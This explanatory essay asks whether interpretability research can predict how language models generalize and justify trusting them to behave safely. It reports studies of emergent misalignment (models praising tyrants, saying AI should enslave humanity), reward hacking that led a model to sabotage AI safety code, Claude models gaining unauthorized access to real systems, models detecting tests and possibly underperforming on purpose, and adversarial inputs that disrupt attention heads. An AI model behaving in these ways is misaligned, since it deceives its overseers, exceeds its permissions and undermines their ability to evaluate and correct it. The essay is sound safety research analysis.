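If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should weaken it. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head in a network spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. The result depended on the type of hierarchical head:

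- Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the positions that break the nesting rule. Networks with these heads did worse on unfamiliar strings after the change, as expected.
- Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if the last symbol's position is one of them. Otherwise, they attend to the positions that obey the rule. Networks with these heads did better after the change.

A sign-matching head could cause errors on a string such as "))((", where the running total is −1, −2, −1 and 0. The last position obeys the rule, so the head attends to it and attends little to the three positions that show the string is wrong. The same could happen in all the unfamiliar test strings, because they all end with a total of zero.

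The reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the forecasts, removing the attention patterns tended to lower accuracy for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. In the question task, removing the relevant heads changed the results by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues therefore present their result as proof that the reversal can happen, not as a general rule.

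They also found that ablating the attention by spreading it evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had a large effect on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. This may be because backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but fail on others.

### Does a good predictor have to be a cause?

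Huang and colleagues argue that only the features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. In their experiments, many internal features predicted right answers on familiar inputs, but very few still did after the inputs changed. Those few were also the ones that affected the model's answers when the researchers intervened on them. A feature that only correlates with right answers may stop doing so when the prompt changes.

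Li and colleagues reply that a forecast needs only a reliable indicator. Geneticists linked red hair to people's response to painkillers by observing many people, without having to trace every step between the two. Causal experiments also use a particular set of inputs, and the correlation of 0.24 shows that their results on one set may tell us little about another. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this view with its finding that attention patterns alone can help distinguish a language model's right predictions from its wrong ones.

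Li and colleagues are right that a predictor doesn't have to be a cause. But they could check their predictor only because they had hundreds of similar networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings they could measure. A developer with one large model rarely has comparable data. Knowing that the model uses a feature gives the developer some reason to rely on that feature when predicting a new case, provided some of the evidence comes from unfamiliar inputs. Counterfactual simulation meets this condition because it tests activations from the new input.

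A small experiment in *PatternMiner* (2026) suggests that intervening on a network's internals can add to what its outputs reveal. Two AI agents studied the same predictions from a network trained on a permutation problem, and each wrote a rule for solving the problem. One agent also saw what happened when researchers swapped attention-head outputs between examples. Its rule worked on 214 of 249 new pairs of examples, compared with 174 for the other agent's. However, the rules described the mathematics, not when the network would fail.

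### Using the same circuit throughout a task

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes measuring how consistently a model uses its components, because a network has room for only so many separate rules. Sun divides a task into subtasks and, for each subtask, ranks the model's internal connections by how much worse the model does without them. Circuit stability is the average correlation between the rankings for two randomly chosen subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, circuit stability is the lowest of these averages.

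Sun tested Gemma-2-2b on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each. The 64 combinations of lengths fell into about five groups with similar circuits. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order doesn't change the answer. The model was also more accurate when the first number was longer, in some cases by over 20 percentage points.

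More stability isn't always better, because a model should treat brackets differently when they change the answer. Brackets make no difference in "not (True)", but "not (False and False)" is true while "not False and False" is false. Another small model, phi-1.5, used different circuits even where the brackets made no difference, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%.

These results show that unstable circuits and uneven accuracy often occur together, but the results are not forecasts. Sun needed problems with known answers to rank the connections for a subtask, and those problems would have been enough to measure accuracy directly. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) avoids this by ranking networks using only their weights. It proves that a network with perfect accuracy on new data must keep each input class's circuit the same and distinct from the circuits for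 other classes. A network that meets this condition can still be inaccurate, because it can apply the same wrong rule everywhere.

### A "visual illusion" for Claude

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a known mechanism to find a new kind of failure in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a new line starts in text with a fixed line width. The model receives text as tokens, which don't directly show how long a line is.

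In one example, the lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it, the line would have 51 characters. The model correctly predicts a line break. If the next word were "tin", it would fit, because the line would have only 46 characters.

The model estimates the number of characters since the last line break and compares it with the width of earlier lines. Other components then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Altering the activations that carry the character count changed whether the model predicted a line break, which supports this account.

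The heads that do the counting normally attend to the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues examined them on a wider range of text and found that, in records of changes to computer code, they sometimes attended to the symbols "@@", which mark the start of a section. The researchers then inserted "@@" into the sentence about aluminum without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to the symbols as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly.

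They also tried 180 pairs of characters. Most made a line break only moderately less probable, and a line break usually remained the model's first choice. A few pairs disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these were related to code. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have a larger effect on the prediction.

This is a good example of predicting behaviour from a mechanism, because few people would think of testing line breaks with "@@". To find the failure, the researchers had to look at both the ordinary line-breaking mechanism and what the same heads did in other kinds of text.

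### From one model to another

Researchers usually study a mechanism in one model, and that model's successor may work differently. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five claims that might carry over from one model to another. Components in two models might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, be in a similar layer, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the models' weights.

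Trott compared heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained with nine random seeds. These heads usually appeared after about 1,000 training steps and developed very similarly over time across seeds, though their positions in the network varied more. Larger models developed the heads earlier and more strongly. A researcher could expect to find such a head in another Pythia model, but would still have to search for it. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the study doesn't show that they all had the same effect on the models' outputs.

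A model's design may also affect whether findings about its internals carry over from one input to another. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared ordinary attention with grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share some of their calculations. In the grouped models, one or two heads dominated each circuit on both easy and hard inputs. The circuits in the ordinary models involved tens or hundreds of heads, and which heads mattered most changed with the difficulty of the input. Monitoring a few known heads would therefore be more promising in the grouped models.

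### The evidence from frontier models

Most of these forecasts are for models much smaller than the best current ones. Li and colleagues' largest bracket transformers have about 153,000 parameters, and their question models have 19 million. Huang and colleagues tried counterfactual simulation on a model with 13 billion parameters, but not on one with 70 billion because of the computation required. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial model, but it dates from 2024, and the successful forecast was only about line breaks. Lee and colleagues still describe detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

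*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that tests such forecasts on stronger models. Entrants receive a difficult mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. They have to predict whether the model will still succeed on most of the changed versions. The changes include new wording, different names, typing errors and irrelevant information. Some versions also remove a necessary fact to test whether the model notices that the problem has no solution.

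For each problem, the organizers write a short program that calculates the answer from inputs such as the side lengths of a triangle. They can then generate many versions of the problem with known answers. They planned to use 180 problems and at least eight of the best models from a mathematics competition, giving about 1,200 cases for training and 240 for the final test.

Even strong models can fail when a problem is reworded or contains typing errors. In examples that the organizers selected, new wording reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem from 100% to 60%, and typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another from 60% to 30%. These results come only from the models' answers, so they don't show whether anyone could have predicted the failures from the models' internals.

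The organizers tried two simple forecasting methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe of its activations was right 58% of the time, and a method based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures varied considerably between test samples. Entrants may also use output probabilities and other external signals, so a winning method may not depend on understanding a mechanism. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a workshop for the competition on 11 December 2026.

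## From a known mechanism to trust in safe behaviour: the argument premise by premise

Even a reliable forecast of a model's answers to mathematics problems wouldn't settle whether to leave the model in charge of anything. Suppose a company wants to give an AI assistant access to its email. In every test, the assistant has asked for confirmation before deleting a message. Whether it will also ask in situations nobody has tested depends on why it asks. An argument for trusting it because of its mechanism needs four premises:

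1. The safe behaviour comes from a mechanism that researchers can identify.
2. The mechanism follows a general rule.
3. The rule is the one the developers intended.
4. The mechanism will stay in control on new inputs.

If all four premises are true, the assistant will ask in the new situations too. The verified circuits in small adding networks come close to meeting all four for numbers of a fixed length.

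The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The other 34% is the chance that the argument gives us no reason to expect the assistant to ask. It isn't the chance that the assistant will misbehave, because the assistant may still ask, for reasons nobody has found.

### Can researchers find the mechanism?

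In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that many of the risks of AI come from not knowing how models work. Companies can test a model for deception by talking to it, but a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. They can block the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards, but they discover each trick only when somebody tries it. Amodei wanted a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. He expected the field to develop one within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

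Amodei's evidence was that researchers had started to find readable parts in large models. They had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and 30 million is at most 3% of that. He also described an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But these teams knew there was a flaw to find, and it is harder to show that a model has none.

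Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) why he no longer believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He agreed that a model's outputs are weak evidence of its honesty, but thought that people who make this point often forget to hold interpretability to the same standard. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so most neurons help represent many unrelated concepts, and the tools for separating these concepts introduce errors. Nanda also doubted that anyone could prove that a mechanism was absent. Researchers can show that the email assistant has a mechanism for asking permission by finding one, but to show that it has no mechanism for deceiving its users, they have to rule one out everywhere in the network.

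A reader replied that this might not be necessary, because researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Others in the discussion answered that existing explanations account for only about 20 to 50% of what they are meant to explain, even though they cover tiny parts of a model. They added that an explanation of 99.9% of a model would probably include a long tail of heuristics, and nobody knows what many individually sensible heuristics might do in combination.

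Nanda still considered interpretability useful as one safeguard among several, because it can fail in different cases from behavioural tests. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and internal tests miss 30%. If the misses are independent, 3% of deceptive models pass both. If the internal tests miss every model that the behavioural tests miss, 10% pass both. Nanda tentatively took "highly reliable" to mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. With tests that each miss 10%, that would take three independent tests, and tests are unlikely to be independent when a capable model is trying to pass them all.

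He considered reading a model's chain of thought an easier first step than interpreting its activations. Some readers were less confident. One expected that the models we most need to control might reason in ways we can't read. Another pointed out that companies work much harder than academic researchers to make a model's outputs sound friendly, so the internals of commercial models may be less misleading than their answers.

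In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his own team was giving up on completely reverse-engineering models in favour of work it could test on today's models. One influence was an Anthropic study of whether Claude could tell that it was being tested, in which simple changes to the activations worked better than more complex methods. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

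Barez and colleagues still count the search for complete understanding among six current approaches to interpretability, but they say it isn't clear whether present methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. For now, researchers can identify mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as adding numbers or choosing between "is" and "are". Being honest with users is a much broader behaviour, and a large model may not have a single mechanism for it.

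### Does the mechanism follow a general rule?

Unlike addition, safe behaviour has no exact definition that gives the right answer for every input. The assistant's developers might say that it should ask before doing anything irreversible. They would then have to decide whether this covers overwriting a draft, cancelling a meeting or sending a reply, which nobody can take back. If they can't define the right behaviour for every case, researchers can't check whether a mechanism always produces it.

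The behavioural evidence isn't encouraging, since models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse them less consistently when the wording changes.

People generally trust a careful colleague without a formal definition of carefulness, because we know a good deal about how people who are careful in one situation behave in others. We have much less experience of this kind with language models, so it is more reasonable to ask for a definition in their case. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risk of losing control of AI, explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models a heuristic for doing well on the benchmarks.

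Developers can also state some of their requirements exactly. "Never call the delete function without a recorded confirmation" is precise enough to check, and a mechanism could follow it without exception. But a programmer can enforce a rule this precise with a few lines of ordinary code, whether or not the model has learned it. Trust in the mechanism therefore matters most for requirements that nobody can state this precisely.

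Gaps in a safety rule are also more dangerous than gaps in a rule for addition. A user with an ordinary sum will almost never notice that an adding network fails on one sum in a million, but some users will look for the one request in a million on which a safety mechanism fails, and tell others when they find it.

### Is it the rule the developers intended?

A network can follow a general rule competently and still pursue the wrong goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

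The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to new levels but its goal doesn't. In another of their games, agents had to collect keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce during training, so picking one up always helped. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

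These experiments are old and used small agents, and the CoinRun failure had an easy remedy. The agents ignored the coin less often when it was placed randomly in as few as 2% of the training levels. But someone first has to notice that the coin is always at the end of the level. The counting and nesting rules for brackets present the same difficulty, except that here the agent acts on its mistake.

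Language models can generalize in a more worrying way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to a request for code with code that had a security flaw, and didn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. In some answers, it praised violent tyrants or said that AI should enslave humanity. The table gives the approximate share of misaligned answers to a small set of such questions.

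| What GPT-4o learned in fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 0% |
| To write insecure code without saying so | 20% |
| To write the same code for users who wanted it for a security class | almost none |
| To write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, tested without the phrase | below 0.1% |
| The same, tested with the phrase | 50% |

On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the share was about 6% for the model in the second row. The same flawed code had almost no wider effect when the user had requested it for a security class, so the code alone didn't cause the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide the flaws.

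A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases across the models tested. Another follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), explains why the effect spreads. The researchers could train a model to give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment, which fitted the data more efficiently and was more robust to random changes in the weights. This agrees with Wang and Murfet's suggestion that training favours solutions whose weights don't have to be set precisely. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict the original result.

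Here the general rule is more dangerous than the heuristic, because a model that had learned only to put flaws in code would have been harmless outside programming.

Developers may reward bad behaviour by accident, even if no careful developer would train a model on thousands of hidden security flaws. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. If the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

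Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored a misaligned model's normal behaviour by fine-tuning it on just a few hundred harmless examples. They also found an internal feature that strongly controls the misalignment and seems to represent a toxic character. This is encouraging for interpretability because developers can monitor the feature, but the researchers found it after they knew that the model misbehaved. At a 20% rate of misbehaviour, the same model also answered normally four times out of five, so we can't predict from the feature alone what it will do on a particular question.

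### Will the mechanism stay in control?

Even if researchers have found the assistant's mechanism for asking permission and are satisfied that it follows the right rule, another mechanism may override it on some inputs. For example, some of the bracket networks seem to have fallen back on a leftover first-symbol rule that had no visible effect on familiar strings. The finding may also apply to only one version of the assistant, because retraining with a new random seed can produce a different rule.

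The difference can be large, as the model with the trigger phrase shows. Someone who studied its internals only on prompts without the phrase could have missed the problem, just as someone who tested only swaps between small sums would miss the exception in "quus".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on the dangers from its own models, has separate arguments for misalignment that is present everywhere and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It calls severe misalignment that is present everywhere very unlikely in these models, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the company trained its current models, and tests of their behaviour. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and its limitations include the possibility that such misalignment is harder to find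 and more harmful than the company expects.

Researchers can partly answer this worry by checking the mechanism while the model runs, as Huang and colleagues did with counterfactual simulation. But for the instruction not to discuss Harry Potter, the method's results were good enough only for choosing which cases a person should review, not for letting the assistant work alone.

Researchers can also look for a particular competing mechanism. Models can already detect in some cases that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. If researchers find the activations that represent this detection, they can suppress them and see whether the model behaves worse. This tests for one suspected mechanism, and there may be others that nobody has thought of.

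### Checking the output

We often trust a result without knowing anything about the mechanism that produced it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct.

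The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for accepting the proof:

- Experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same raw proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

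None of these reasons depends on how Claude works. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the release that all 175,187 modules had compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers checked the full proof in under 28 minutes.

We now have to trust the checkers instead of Claude, and they are much easier to understand. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they never accept a false proof. The checkers also worked on an inert copy, which malicious code in the original files could not have affected. So even a model trying to deceive its users would have had very little opportunity to do so.

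Checking a proof doesn't show that the formal statement means what was intended. If Mathlib had stated the hypothesis wrongly, every checker could have worked perfectly and still certified the wrong theorem, which is why two of the four reasons concern the statement.

For the email assistant, a simple program can check that each deletion has a recorded confirmation, but such a program can't check whether a reply is misleading or whether the assistant's advice is good, because nobody can state those requirements exactly. A second language model could look for problems in the replies, and companies do use models as monitors. But the second model is also a neural network, so we would need a reason to trust it as well. A check also helps little if it comes after the assistant has done something irreversible.

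### Restricting the domain and accepting some failures

A developer can instead keep a system on inputs for which there is good evidence. The driverless taxi company Waymo began in fenced-off areas of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and laid out on a grid and the weather was predictably sunny. Its cars had safety drivers on board. According to Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people have on the same roads. Comparing these crash rates does not require a complete account of the cars' neural networks.

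Such a comparison depends on stating what rate of failure people will accept. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials have to resemble actual use, the tester has to recognize failures, and no single failure can be so bad that even a low rate is unacceptable. Crashes on familiar roads fit these conditions fairly well, but requests to a general assistant don't, because users can deliberately choose unusual ones and a subtly dishonest answer may go unnoticed.

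A restriction also has to work in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models were taking part in hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error they were connected to the open internet.

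Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other case as severe. Hacking is acceptable inside a closed simulation, so the test's safety depended largely on the simulation being closed.

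An assistant with open-ended duties cannot do its job if it is confined to a narrow domain. The company can deny it access to the payment system or limit it to drafting replies, and each restriction removes some ways to cause harm. But the company still needs another reason to trust the assistant with whatever it remains free to do.

### Relying on what a model cannot do

Limited capability is the only one of these grounds that covers all of a model's open-ended behaviour. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, we can rule out that harm without knowing what the model would do in every situation. For the same reason, researchers in AI control, who design safeguards meant to work even if a model is hostile, often rely on claims about what an AI can't do.

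Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, assessed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess, but mostly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

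The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

This ground gets weaker as models improve. METR's 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, relied partly on those models' limited capabilities, and newer models are much more capable. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

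Limited capability also rules out only the harms that a model is unable to cause. A model that can't escape human control can still delete the wrong emails or mislead a customer, so the company with the email assistant gets little help from METR's conclusion.

Developers have to measure a model's capabilities to know what it can't do, but a model that recognized a test might do badly on purpose. Anthropic therefore begins its argument about misalignment by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.
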